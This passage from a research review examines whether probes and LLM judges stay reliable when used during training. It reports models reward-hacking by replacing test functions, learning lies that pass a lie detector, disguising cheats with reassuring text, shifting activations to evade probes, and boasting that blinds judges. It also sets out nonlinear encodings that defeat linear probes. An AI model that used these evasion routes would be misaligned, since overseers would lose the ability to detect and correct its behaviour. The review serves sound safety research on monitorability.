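Suppose the correct answer is c + 2u, where c and u are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder produces z = (c, u), and the head is w = (1, 2). Removing the second number leaves h = (c, 0), so the prediction becomes c and the error is −2u. With a step size of 0.1, one training step changes the encoder's output to (c + 0.2u, u). After five steps, the weight of u in the prediction has risen from 0 to about 1.03, roughly half its original value of 2.

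A probe that reads the second number of h gets 0 for every input, but a new probe on the first number can partly read u. That number now holds both u and the core feature c, so if the researchers removed it as well, they would destroy c.

This can happen without the model having a goal of hiding anything, because gradient descent restores whatever lowers the error. Large language models give gradient descent more ways to do this. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to a running total, and gradient descent pushes every block below the point where u is removed equally to write u back.

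A short training run may end before the model has fully rebuilt the encoding. In a simplified version of the calculation, u has a 0.95 correlation with a combination of core features, and the model at first compensates by relying more on those features. If training stops when this compensation peaks, the model relies on u only 53% as much as before, and only 2% of the extra error remains. With further training, its reliance on u returns to the original level, which is a concern for agents that keep learning.

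### Moved, erased or encoded as a product

Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2, an image model, to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In the training pictures, every landbird appeared against land and every waterbird against water, so the model could succeed using only the background. The researchers tried several ways to stop the model from relying on the background, and saw three outcomes.

When training penalised the model for relying on the background along a fixed direction, the encoding moved to a different direction. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this change, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to 95%. When the direction was recomputed only every 5,000 steps, the model's reliance on the background returned after each update.

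An old probe can still work after the direction it reads has changed. Suppose the difference between the average harmful and average safe activation changes from (2, 0) to (2, 2.4), a turn of about 50°. On a probe with weights (1, 0), the two averages' scores still differ by 2. Similarly, in one of the harmfulness experiments, training Mistral with rewards from a frozen copy turned its harmfulness direction by about 50°, yet the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84.

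Erasure occurred with the kind of penalty that the researchers also used against sycophancy. A model can satisfy this penalty by no longer encoding the property, and DINOv2 did so at least partly. The AUROC of newly trained probes, both linear and nonlinear, fell from 0.98 to 0.84. The two-layer model doesn't predict this outcome. Blocking the gradient through the penalty's activation term prevented erasure, so DINOv2 stopped using the background but probes could still read it. This is often preferable to erasure, since a model has to represent harm to recognise a harmful request and refuse it.

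The third outcome is a nonlinear code. Suppose an activation has two numbers. For deceptive answers it is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and for honest answers it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with the two options equally common in each group. Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear probe gives them the same average score, and its AUROC is 0.5 whatever its weights. Multiplying the two numbers separates the groups perfectly, because the product is 1 for every deceptive answer and −1 for every honest one.

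*LEACE* (2023) proves that if all groups have the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any of the usual (convex) losses. If the averages differ, some linear probe can do better than a constant guess. The paper also introduces a method that makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

A later layer can still use a code that a linear probe can't read. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units can compute an absolute value, so four can compute

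(|h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂|) / 2

In the example, this value is 1 for deceptive answers and −1 for honest ones, so a linear layer can then read it. When Fel and colleagues applied the LEACE method at the ninth block of DINOv2, the original probe's AUROC for the background fell to 0.44, and a new linear probe reached only 0.59. A nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers.

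### What frequent refitting does

If a property keeps moving, the obvious response is to keep updating the direction that training removes. Fel and colleagues tested this in a toy residual network with one ReLU block before the point of removal and one after it. They recomputed the direction at regular intervals over 6,000 training steps and measured R², the share of the unwanted feature's variation that a probe explains.

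When refits were 20 or more steps apart, the network rebuilt a linear encoding each time, and a linear probe read it with an R² of 0.90–0.93. A fresh removal then cut accuracy to about 0.50, no better than guessing. The network could have reached 0.652 without the unwanted feature, so the removal must also have damaged the core features, as in the example with c and u.

With 10 or fewer steps between refits, the linear probe recovered almost none of the unwanted feature (R² of at most 0.014), but a nonlinear probe reached an R² of 0.99. The network's accuracy after a fresh removal was 0.80, close to the best possible 0.806. The network was still using the feature almost fully, encoded much like the product above.

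A weak version of this nonlinear code exists in any ReLU layer that mixes features, so refitting didn't create it. Right after the first removal, a nonlinear probe could already read the feature with an R² of 0.98. But the block above had not learned to decode the code, so at first training did little to strengthen it. The linear encoding grows much faster, but each refit removes it, so the nonlinear code, which survives every refit, eventually replaces the linear one. When the researchers removed the upper block and left only a linear head, the network couldn't use the nonlinear code and its accuracy fell to 0.50.

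The boundary between 10 and 20 steps is uncertain because it comes from a single random seed. In five separate runs with refits every 20 steps, the networks at first rebuilt a linear encoding, which a linear probe still read well at step 500. By steps 600–800, all five had switched to the nonlinear code. At that point, the linear probe's R² just before each refit was only 0.12–0.27, compared with 0.95–0.96 for a nonlinear probe. A refit schedule that looks safe early in training may therefore fail later, which matters more for a continual learner than for a model with a short training run.

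### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitoring to find out what has happened to a property. Each level changes more of the original monitor than the one before.

| Level | Monitor | What it can catch | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same probe | A property that the old weights still detect | The encoding moves out of the probe's reach |
| 2 | New linear probe, same layer | A property that has moved to another direction | The code is nonlinear, or the layer no longer holds the property |
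| 3 | New nonlinear probe, same layer | A nonlinear code, such as a product | The layer no longer holds the property, or the code is too complex for the probe |
| 4 | Probe on another layer | A code that later layers have decoded, or a property erased from only one layer | No layer encodes the property readably |
| 5 | Different model that reads the input or output | Bad behaviour visible in the text, even after erasure | The text looks harmless |

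Level 5 provides no evidence about whether the property is readable inside the original model. It also can't replace the other levels when an agent writes convincing disguises.

These checks need a probe trained separately from the one used in training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race from a second classifier that learned alongside it. The second classifier's accuracy fell to 49%, about the 50% expected from guessing, but a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished network's activations, reached 56%. The researchers also tried stronger classifiers, groups of classifiers and periodic restarts, but none of these removed all the information.

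Level 3 results are harder to interpret than level 2 results because there are many kinds of nonlinear probe. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) could prevent a particular nonlinear classifier from reading a property, but the protection didn't carry over to other kinds. If one nonlinear probe fails, another may still work, so a single failure doesn't prove that the information has been erased.

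A probe's success can also be misleading. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a sufficiently flexible probe may succeed because of its own computing power rather than how the model represents the property. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example from models of atoms and molecules. After linear removal of chemical composition, a linear probe for average atomic mass had an R² of about 0, as expected. Boosted decision trees, a flexible nonlinear method, still reached 0.68–0.95 by reconstructing the mass from what remained.

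Any probe whose readings hold up on new examples is useful for monitoring, but its success doesn't show that the model itself uses the code. In the toy network, the nonlinear probe worked before the upper block had learned to decode anything. To test whether the model uses the code, a researcher can remove the linear encoding and see whether the behaviour that depends on it continues.

### Evidence from language models

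The theory applies when training removes a property from the activations or penalises it there. A monitor that only reads activations doesn't change the model's predictions or add a gradient, so it doesn't cause the model to rebuild the property. Its probe can still fail through ordinary drift in the activations. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), for example, probes fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and realigning the activations without labels restored the probes in all nine cases tested.

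In the Countdown and harmfulness experiments, new linear probes mostly recovered the property even after researchers had trained the language models directly on probe scores. Fel and colleagues also looked for a nonlinear code in the harmfulness runs. A small neural network probe improved on a new linear probe by only 0.02–0.04 AUROC, and the gain was similar in a model trained without any penalty for harm. In some of these runs, the researchers refitted the probe after every update, which would be the schedule most likely to produce a nonlinear code in the toy network. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, harmfulness and dishonesty remained linearly readable even after training against nonlinear probes.

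At least two things could explain why the language models and the toy network behaved differently, though no experiment has separated them. First, penalizing a probe's score is weaker than deleting a direction, so it leaves some linear information in place. Second, the language models could easily avoid the penalty by writing something else, whereas the toy network could regain its accuracy only by recovering the unwanted feature. The language-model results are encouraging, but they don't cover agents that can earn their reward only by cheating, and those agents would benefit most from encoding the information nonlinearly.

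### Refitting a monitor whose verdicts leak

Suppose a developer refits an agent's linear monitor on a schedule while the monitor's verdicts influence what the agent learns. The theory is most relevant if the verdicts leak into training as an attached score, because training then acts directly on the activations.

If the probe is refit infrequently, the property may move soon after each refit, and the monitor then misses it until the next one. In the toy network without refits, a linear probe could read the rebuilt feature perfectly within 100 steps. A large model would take a different number of steps, but a single retraining cycle could still be long enough for the encoding to move. More frequent refits shorten these gaps, but they may also favour codes that no linear probe can read. Under any schedule, the pressure to evade the monitor lasts as long as the bad behaviour improves the agent's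 reward.

If the probe's verdicts affect training only through blocked actions or detached penalties, the theory doesn't predict this kind of rebuilding. The agent is then more likely to change its text, and refitting the probe won't help much if the new text leaves nothing for the probe to detect.

A developer can check for a nonlinear code at every refit by training a small nonlinear probe on the same labelled examples and comparing its performance with the linear probe's. A nonlinear probe often does slightly better anyway, so the developer should compare the gap with the one in the original model. A gap that widens over successive updates would be a warning, and linear probes on later layers could show whether the model is decoding the property there. The check takes little extra work because the developer already needs the labels for the refit. Like the refit, it covers only known kinds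 of misbehaviour.

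## Does weak, scattered pressure change the behaviour or hide it?

Weak pressure from a monitor may neither change the behaviour nor hide it. In the most thorough experiment so far, the model learned to cheat despite light or infrequent penalties, and it didn't need to hide the cheating. Stronger penalties reduced cheating but also tended to make the model's activations harder for the probe to read. These results come from runs of a few hundred updates, and nobody has measured the effect of very weak pressure over many thousands.

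### A coding task with a loophole

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks in which it could earn reward without doing the work properly. They switched off its written reasoning. They ran each setting ten times because the same setting can produce cheating in one run and not in another.

The main task was a set of 992 programming problems, which the model initially solved in about 20% of attempts. A correct solution earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. The prompt named the function that would test the code. If the model wrote its own function with that name, the new function replaced the real tests, so a wrong solution could earn full marks. Nobody had prompted or trained the model to do this, but it learned to in all ten runs without a monitor.

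The researchers then added one of two monitors. The first was a probe trained on unrelated examples of deception, which read the learner's current activations. The second was a judge, a much larger language model that read the answers. Normally, a flagged answer lost 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned, and no gradient passed through the monitor. With either monitor, most runs still ended in cheating. (The researchers counted a run as cheating if cheats outnumbered correct solutions or if the answers had broken down.)

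### When cheating still pays

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points before any penalty, so on average

reward for cheating = 3.5 − 3 × recall

reward for trying honestly = 0.5 + 3 × solve rate − 3 × false-positive rate

Wong and colleagues make this comparison for a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time. They use a solve rate of 35%, which is about the level when cheating starts to rise quickly. The other rows of this table apply the same formulas to the other monitors, using their error rates from before training.

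| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Cheating earns | Honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, usual threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 3.11 | 1.53 |

With the probe at its usual threshold, cheating earns more reward than honest work even if the model never learns to disguise anything. The two earn about the same reward with the judge, so a small loss of recall is enough to give cheating the higher reward. A strict threshold barely reduces the reward for cheating.

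This fits what happened when the researchers halved the penalty or made the probe's threshold stricter. These weak penalties did not reduce cheating at all. The model learned to cheat despite the occasional penalty, and it did not learn to evade the monitor first or at the same time. An agent that starts cheating under a monitor that misses some cheating has therefore not necessarily learned to hide, because the pressure may have been too weak to change its behaviour.

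To compare settings, the researchers measured the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before cheating emerged. Settings with a higher ratio tended to have fewer runs that ended in cheating (correlation of −0.65).

The type of error mattered as well as the amount. The researchers created the simulated monitors by flipping the true labels at random, so the model could not learn a pattern in their mistakes. The versions with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, both at preventing cheating and at preserving the model's coding ability. This was easy for the 70% version, since most runs with the real monitors ended in cheating. Still, the comparison shows that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how useful it will be during training. Four language-model judges also had similar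 scores before training, but the more capable ones held up better. By the end, the model solved 19.4% of test problems honestly with the best judge, compared with 12.7% with the original one.

### Disguise first, changed activations later

When the penalty was large enough to matter, the model learned to evade. With the judge as its monitor, more of its cheating answers included reassuring explanations. For example, 29% of cheating answers explained the solution after the code, up from 5% without a monitor. Each such feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single one explains why the judge failed.

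In every run that used the probe and a penalty, semantic evasion came first. Representation evasion came later, after cheating had become the model's main behaviour. When Wong and colleagues ran the same text through the original and trained models, the usual probe's scores averaged 0.24 lower for the trained model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The activations change mainly after cheating has taken over, probably because of how GRPO compares answers, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem cheat successfully and the probe flags four of them. Twelve answers earn 3.5 and four earn 0.5, so the average is 2.75 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. The unflagged cheats then have an advantage of +0.58 and the flagged ones −1.73. Every answer earns the same task reward, so the whole update depends on the probe. If some of the cheats went unflagged because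 of small differences in the model's activations, training reinforces whatever produced those differences.

The change was also fairly local. The penalty used a probe at layer 22 of 36. Scores from similar probes fell at layers 18 and 22, stayed the same at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. The largest fall was at the monitored layer, which suggests that the penalty caused it, although ordinary drift could also affect some layers more than others.

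Larger penalties tended to produce more of this change, but the correlation was weak (−0.24), with penalty size explaining only about 6% of the variation between runs. Very strong penalties caused a different problem. In one setting, the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and could reach twice the value of a correct solution. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped attempting the problems and wrote empty, trivial or garbled answers that the probe scored low.

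### A probe can fail even when nobody cheats

In the most worrying run, the model never took up cheating. The researchers had made the probe more sensitive, so that it caught 88% of cheating in advance tests but also flagged 40% of other answers. During the run, the probe initially flagged about 60% of the model's answers. These were all false alarms, and each carried a 3-point penalty. Over 400 steps, the model's activations shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing.

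On this run's own answers, the shift made the probe more accurate, because there was no cheating to find. Wong and colleagues then had the trained model read stored examples of cheating from other runs. The probe caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training. If the agent had started to cheat later, the monitor would have missed about half of the cheating. The damage to the monitor is the same as in evasion, though this isn't quite evasion because there was no bad behaviour to hide. In a continual learner, frequent false alarms during months of good behaviour could therefore make a probe less effective.

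This run also shows the limits of the arithmetic above. Recall of 88% and a false-positive rate of 40% give average rewards of 0.86 for cheating and 0.36 for an honest attempt, yet cheating never spread. Averages taken before training don't include how quickly a model discovers a cheat or how the error rates change as it learns.

A more specialised probe had similar side effects. The researchers trained it on cheating answers from three earlier runs of the same coding task. When they repeated those runs with the data in the same order, the probe prevented cheating and its scores didn't drift. In seven runs with the data in a new order, it still suppressed cheating, but its scores on the same text fell by 0.32. A developer who checked only the agent's behaviour would have missed this drop.

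### Dropping flagged answers

Screening completely prevented this drift when the monitor was a probe, but the model still cheated and found text that scored low. Screening had no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

The earlier example suggests why the activations did not change. If all 16 answers cheat and the developer drops the four flagged ones, the other 12 have the same reward. Their advantages are all zero, so training does not push the model toward a lower probe score. With a penalty, the flagged answers stay in the comparison and lower the average reward, which gives the unflagged ones positive advantages.

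Screening was unreliable even with perfect labels. Wong and colleagues defined a cheat as an answer that replaced the tests, passed its own tests and failed the real ones. They dropped exactly these answers from the training data, but four of ten runs still ended in cheating. Answers that replaced the tests but solved the problem correctly, or failed even their own tests, didn't count as cheating. They stayed in the training data, so the habit of replacing the tests spread. Penalising the cheats instead of dropping them would have made them less likely and so worked against the habit.

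A real agent's monitor will have the same difficulty detecting near misses, such as an agent that looks for a password and doesn't find it. The researchers therefore recommend combining screening with a sensitive threshold, which drops many of the near misses too. This leaves less training data, because the sensitive threshold also drops a lot of good work.

### When honest work is easier

Making honest work more rewarding also reduced cheating. Wong and colleagues replaced many of the hard programming problems with easier ones, which raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without any monitor, the share of runs that ended in cheating then fell from 100% to 60%, and cheating started about 70 steps later. Easier problems also helped when a monitor was running. Extending the runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the results, so the easier problems had not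 just delayed the cheating. The researchers didn't extend the other runs because of the cost.

They then tried to apply these lessons to their other two tasks. In one, the model answered patients' medical questions and could earn half marks by agreeing with a wrong diagnosis the patient suggested. A penalty from an ordinary probe made no difference. With a more sensitive threshold, easier questions and screening instead of a penalty, the model agreed with wrong diagnoses 22.4 percentage points less often than without a monitor. This rate matched that of a model trained without the loophole, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

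In the other task, the model wrote short biographies and earned extra reward for detail, which it could supply by inventing facts. An improved judge reduced the rate of invention by 86 points, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of invented facts in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the experiment. With the probe, easier biographies and screening made the results slightly worse. Good design helps, but it can't make up for a monitor that doesn't detect the behaviour.

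### Does the penalty cause the drift?

Taufeeque and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about penalties in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). They gave models short programming exercises and let them see the test their code had to pass. Because of a penalty on length, models could earn the most reward by writing code that returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers added a penalty from a deception probe and varied the sizes of this penalty and the KL penalty.

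Larger probe penalties and larger KL penalties both made honest solutions more likely. The KL penalty helped because it kept the model close to the original, which rarely cheated and rarely wrote the contorted justifications that got cheats past the probe. In all four models studied, when both penalties were large enough, the honest models passed as many tests as models that had never had an incentive to cheat. The models that did learn to evade the probe did so mostly by writing different text, and their answers often scored lower on the probe than honest ones. Retraining the probe during the run barely changed how often models became honest.

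The study also found serious drift without any probe penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these exercises reduced the AUROC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The models also said more often that such shortcuts were acceptable, in 45–65% of responses compared with 10–40% before. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the models had come to represent the cheating as honest. A new probe trained on examples from the task still detected the cheating perfectly. Adding a probe penalty did not increase the drift.

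Wong and colleagues present their result as contrary to this, because ordinary reward penalties were enough to teach representation evasion in their runs. Both groups agree that no gradient passes through the probe in such training, so they disagree about indirect effects. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

How much a penalty can worsen a probe depends partly on how much the probe would have drifted anyway. If ordinary training already reduces a near-perfect probe to chance, a penalty can hardly make it worse. Screening gives a rough comparison in the tasks that Wong's team used. With screening, the model still learned to cheat, but the probe's scores on fixed text didn't change. That is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drift in their other runs, although screening also changes which examples the model learns from.

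The studies also differ in how easily the model could earn its reward honestly. The exercises in *The Obfuscation Atlas* were simple, while Qwen3-4B initially failed about 80% of its attempts. In Gupta and Jenner's experiment, where the model had no honest way to earn the reward, changed activations accounted for about 30% of the evasion. These results fit the idea that a penalty causes more drift when the model has fewer honest ways to earn its reward. This remains a guess, because nobody has measured the drift while varying only the difficulty.

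Fel and colleagues' runs with a forbidden file fall somewhere in between. A detached score did only modest damage to the original probe, and the model had an easy honest option. Together, these results suggest that a detached penalty can cause representation evasion but doesn't always, and that ordinary training alone can do as much damage.

### Lies that pass through a labelling step

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe only to help label training data. Each of their 65,000 examples contained background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. For instance, the background might describe an incident, and a company's finance chief might ask an assistant whether anything had gone wrong recently.

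The simulated reviewers valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. Their labels ranked an undetected lie above the truth about 73% of the time, but a detected lie only 5% of the time. A reward model learned from these labels, and Llama-3.1-8B then learned from the reward model using GRPO. The probe's verdicts therefore affected Llama only through the labels and the reward model.

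If the probe catches a share t of lies, a typical lie is worth

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

A typical lie is worth less than the truth whenever the detection rate, t, is above one third. A model that couldn't tell which lies the probe would detect should therefore have become honest at fairly low detection rates. But the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detection rate was below about 70–75%. At a detection rate of 60%, a typical lie is worth 0.2, but a lie that reliably evades the probe is worth 2. The models had learned which lies would evade the probe used in labelling, and almost all of their lies did.

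This failure differs from the one in the coding task, where penalties were so weak that ordinary cheating still increased the model's reward and it had no need to hide. Here, the model gained nothing from ordinary lies but found others that were better at evading detection. A detection rate high enough to remove the average gain from bad behaviour can still leave a large reward for evasion.

High detection rates made the trained model mostly honest. When the probe caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the model's answers were deceptive. With so few undetected lies in the data, the reward model probably couldn't learn what they had in common. Cundy and Gleave warn that larger models may learn from fewer examples, so a detection rate that is safe for a small model might not be safe for a large one.

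The KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from a mostly honest reference model, mattered most when detection was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought the lying rate close to zero. With weak penalties (β, the penalty's strength, below 0.05), about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a detection rate of about 90%, changing β made much less difference. The researchers doubt that developers could use such a strong penalty on the most capable models, because developers of reasoning models have been using smaller and smaller values of β. Wong's team used 0.001 in the coding experiments.

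Learning from fixed examples was much safer than learning from the model's own attempts. With DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, fewer than 25% of answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates. The model never tried new lies during training, so it had less chance to discover which ones worked. Continual learning is usually riskier, because the agent makes new attempts in its daily work and learns which ones succeed.

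In one run, 93% of answers were lies and nearly all scored below the threshold, but many still scored much higher than truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but also caused more false alarms. The researchers measured these scores on the original model's activations, so we can't tell from them whether the trained model's own activations had changed.

### How a small pressure could add up

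A continual learner might experience far less pressure per update than any of these models, but over many more updates. An idealised calculation shows why the number of updates matters. Suppose an agent has a habit that its monitor flags and a similar habit that escapes it, and that each update multiplies the odds of the evasive habit against the flagged one by e^0.001, or about 1.001. After n updates,

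new odds = starting odds × e^(0.001 × n)

The odds grow by a factor of 2.7 after 1,000 updates and by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, after 10,000. At Composer's pace of about 1,750 releases a year, 10,000 releases would take nearly six years, but a single release can contain many updates to the weights.

Honest behaviour also escapes the monitor and gains the same advantage as disguised cheating, so the agent doesn't necessarily become evasive. Suppose the agent starts with 98.9% flagged cheating, 1% honest work and 0.1% disguised cheating. If the monitor is the only influence, 10,000 updates leave it with about 0.4% flagged cheating, 90.5% honest work and 9.1% disguised cheating. Honest work is still ten times as common as disguised cheating, because the pressure reduces flagged cheating without changing the ratio between the other two.

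The task reward can overturn this result. If disguised cheating succeeds slightly more often than honest work, each update might also multiply its odds relative to honest work by e^0.0005. Over 10,000 updates, that compounds to a factor of e^5, or about 148, and the agent ends up cheating in disguise about 94% of the time. If honest work has the same small advantage instead, disguised cheating almost disappears. For a long-running agent, a tiny difference in success rate between the two can matter more than the monitor does.

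Real training won't follow the formula exactly. An agent that never happens to try a disguise can't learn from it, and the advantage shrinks once flagged behaviour has become rare. Updates are also noisy. Suppose random effects shift the logarithm of the odds by about 0.05 per update, 50 times the steady effect of 0.001. Independent random shifts partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of updates:

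| Updates | Steady shift | Typical random shift |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 |

In an experiment with ten runs of 400 updates, the average shift would be 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.3, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The same pressure would produce an obvious shift after 10,000 updates, so short experiments that find nothing can't rule out a slow effect.

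### What a KL penalty can limit

A KL penalty can stop this growth if it always compares the agent with the same reference model. With a penalty of weight β, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × e^(reward / β)

If two answers differ in reward by 1 and β is 10, training can therefore change the odds between them by a factor of at most e^0.1 (about 11%), however long it lasts.

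The limit disappears if the developer replaces the reference with the latest checkpoint after every cycle. Each cycle can then multiply the odds by another e^0.1. Over 100 cycles, the odds can grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, even though each checkpoint would look almost identical to the one before it.

A fixed reference limits a continual learner's useful learning as well as its evasion. It also helps only if the reference model is mostly honest. A developer might keep a tight limit on behaviour that matters for safety and a looser one elsewhere, but none of these experiments tested this.

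### Weak pressure in large training runs

The nearest real case involves written reasoning instead of activations. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders could read the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during parts of their training. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure of this kind would make models harder to monitor.

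Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but it explains how a rare effect could have escaped notice. The affected grader scored about 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader had penalised only those mentions, about 15 episodes in every million would have carried the penalty. The model could still have learned to stop mentioning such goals without its reasoning changing in any way that OpenAI tested.

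The review also offers a rule of thumb for comparing weak and strong pressure. If the reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth as much variation in the reward as all factors combined, training should change the reasoning about as much as full pressure on one ten-thousandth as many episodes. A billion episodes would then match 100,000 at full pressure, which is about the size of a single coding run by Wong's team. The rule holds for simple training methods with very small steps, and Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against it, but nobody seems to have tested it at this scale.

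Some direct evidence is reassuring. OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning, and all but one involved more affected samples than any released model had. The properties OpenAI examined didn't change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties but points out that others, such as rare admissions of bad intentions, might change faster.

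### What no experiment has tested

No published experiment has exposed an agent to months of sparse, delayed and mixed signals from an activation monitor. The coding runs penalised each flagged answer immediately, and the model learned from all its attempts in the same way. A deployed agent might be blocked once in 1,000 tasks, receive a complaint about another task a week later and find a note about a third in its memory. By the time the complaint arrives, the agent's weights may have changed, and an update based on the complaint might affect a different habit from the one that caused the flag.

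Such delays could spread the pressure too thinly to do harm, or they could hide it, because a developer would find it hard to trace a change in behaviour to one of many small influences. The signals can also conflict, as when a block discourages one shortcut but a satisfied customer rewards the agent for finding another. The calculation above assumes that these influences add up to a small, steady advantage, but the real advantage could easily be larger or smaller.

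A useful experiment would train several copies of an agent for at least 10,000 updates, with the monitor influencing, say, 10%, 1%, 0.1% or none of their episodes. If the odds of evasion rose in proportion to the pressure, developers could estimate the effect of a small leak from short runs with a larger one. If evasion appeared only above some minimum pressure, small leaks would be much less worrying. Some tasks would also have to be impossible for the agent to complete honestly, because existing experiments found the most trouble with those.

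## Do monitors that are kept out of training stay reliable?

Monitors kept out of training often stay reliable, but training against one monitor sometimes makes the others worse too. Most of the direct evidence comes from one small experiment, where the damage was hard to predict and depended heavily on which monitor the researchers trained against.

### Why some test has to stay out

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, sees no strong reason in principle to train on a model's behaviour but never on its reasoning. He does insist that developers keep at least one test out of training and avoid training on anything remotely similar to it. Otherwise they can't tell whether the model has improved or has learned to pass the test. A monitor used only to check the result of training is called a held-out monitor. Kokotajlo thinks written reasoning is the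 best candidate for this role and would ideally have several such tests.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* gives the reason for this rule. Once a developer has trained a model against a monitor, the model will probably get good scores from that monitor whether or not it behaves well, so a good score is no longer strong evidence of good behavior.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) gives a numerical example comparing the use of a test to screen trained models with training on that test. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model, and only 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains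 on the test instead, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change in its weights to pass, nearly every model will pass, and the chance that one is aligned is probably still about 10%.

The 50% figure holds only if the test stays as good as it was. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on very similar tests can make a held-out test less informative. If such training raised the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 60%, then 54 misaligned models would pass along with the 9 aligned ones, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would fall to 14%. The reply also objects that the attempts aren't independent. The same people usually come up with all the ideas, so each failure is a reason to expect less of the remaining attempts.

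### An experiment with six monitors

In 2026, researchers at Aether, an AI safety research group, measured how much training against one monitor damages others. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the short programming exercises from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, where code passes if it returns the expected answer to a visible test. The reward was essentially

task reward − λ × suspicion score

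where the suspicion score runs from 0 to 1. In many runs λ was 1. To encourage cheating, the researchers also tried 0.5 and a penalty that rose from 0 to 1 during the run. Cheating was tempting because models that stayed honest never solved more than about 60% of the exercises.

Two language models served as monitors. Claude Haiku 3, the weak one, had an AUROC of 0.90 on example cheats, and DeepSeek-chat, the strong one, had 0.99. Each came in two versions, one that read only the answer and one that also read the written reasoning. Two linear probes were also used, a general deception probe and one trained on honest and cheating solutions to these exercises. Each run trained against one monitor and held out the rest, except for control runs, which had no penalty.

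The probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the learner's text, so any loss of accuracy had to come from changes in what the learner wrote. The experiment therefore couldn't detect drift in the learner's representations.

The researchers separated two ways in which a monitor can fail. The average score of the cheats can fall, so that fewer of them reach a threshold set before training. Or cheats and honest answers can become harder to tell apart, which the researchers measured with

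d′ = (average score of cheats − average score of honest answers) / standard deviation

If both groups of scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2). A d′ of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and a d′ of 2 gives about 0.92.

### What happened to the held-out monitors

The model rarely evaded the strong monitor. Training against it seemed to make most of the other monitors better at separating cheats from honest answers. Training against one version of the weak monitor also led to much lower scores for cheats from the other version, which is unsurprising because both versions use the same language model.

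The effects of training against one type of monitor on the other are more worrying, because language-model monitors and probes work so differently. Training against the weak monitors made the probes worse at separating cheats from honest answers. Training against a probe reduced d′ for all the language-model monitors, possibly by more than for the other probe, although the error bars are wide. These comparisons subtract the decline in the control runs, where most monitors got slightly worse without any penalty.

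One run shows how a held-out monitor can get worse without giving cheats lower scores. The researchers trained against the version of the weak monitor that also read the reasoning, and the model began to write hundreds of times that its code was perfect and excellent. The weak monitors then gave its cheats scores near zero. The strong monitor gave this boasting high scores, but the model also boasted about its correct solutions, so their scores rose towards those of the cheats. For the strong monitor that read the reasoning, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. The weak monitors and both probes ended up no better than guessing. The probes scored everything as suspicious, possibly because the model was always writing about cheating.

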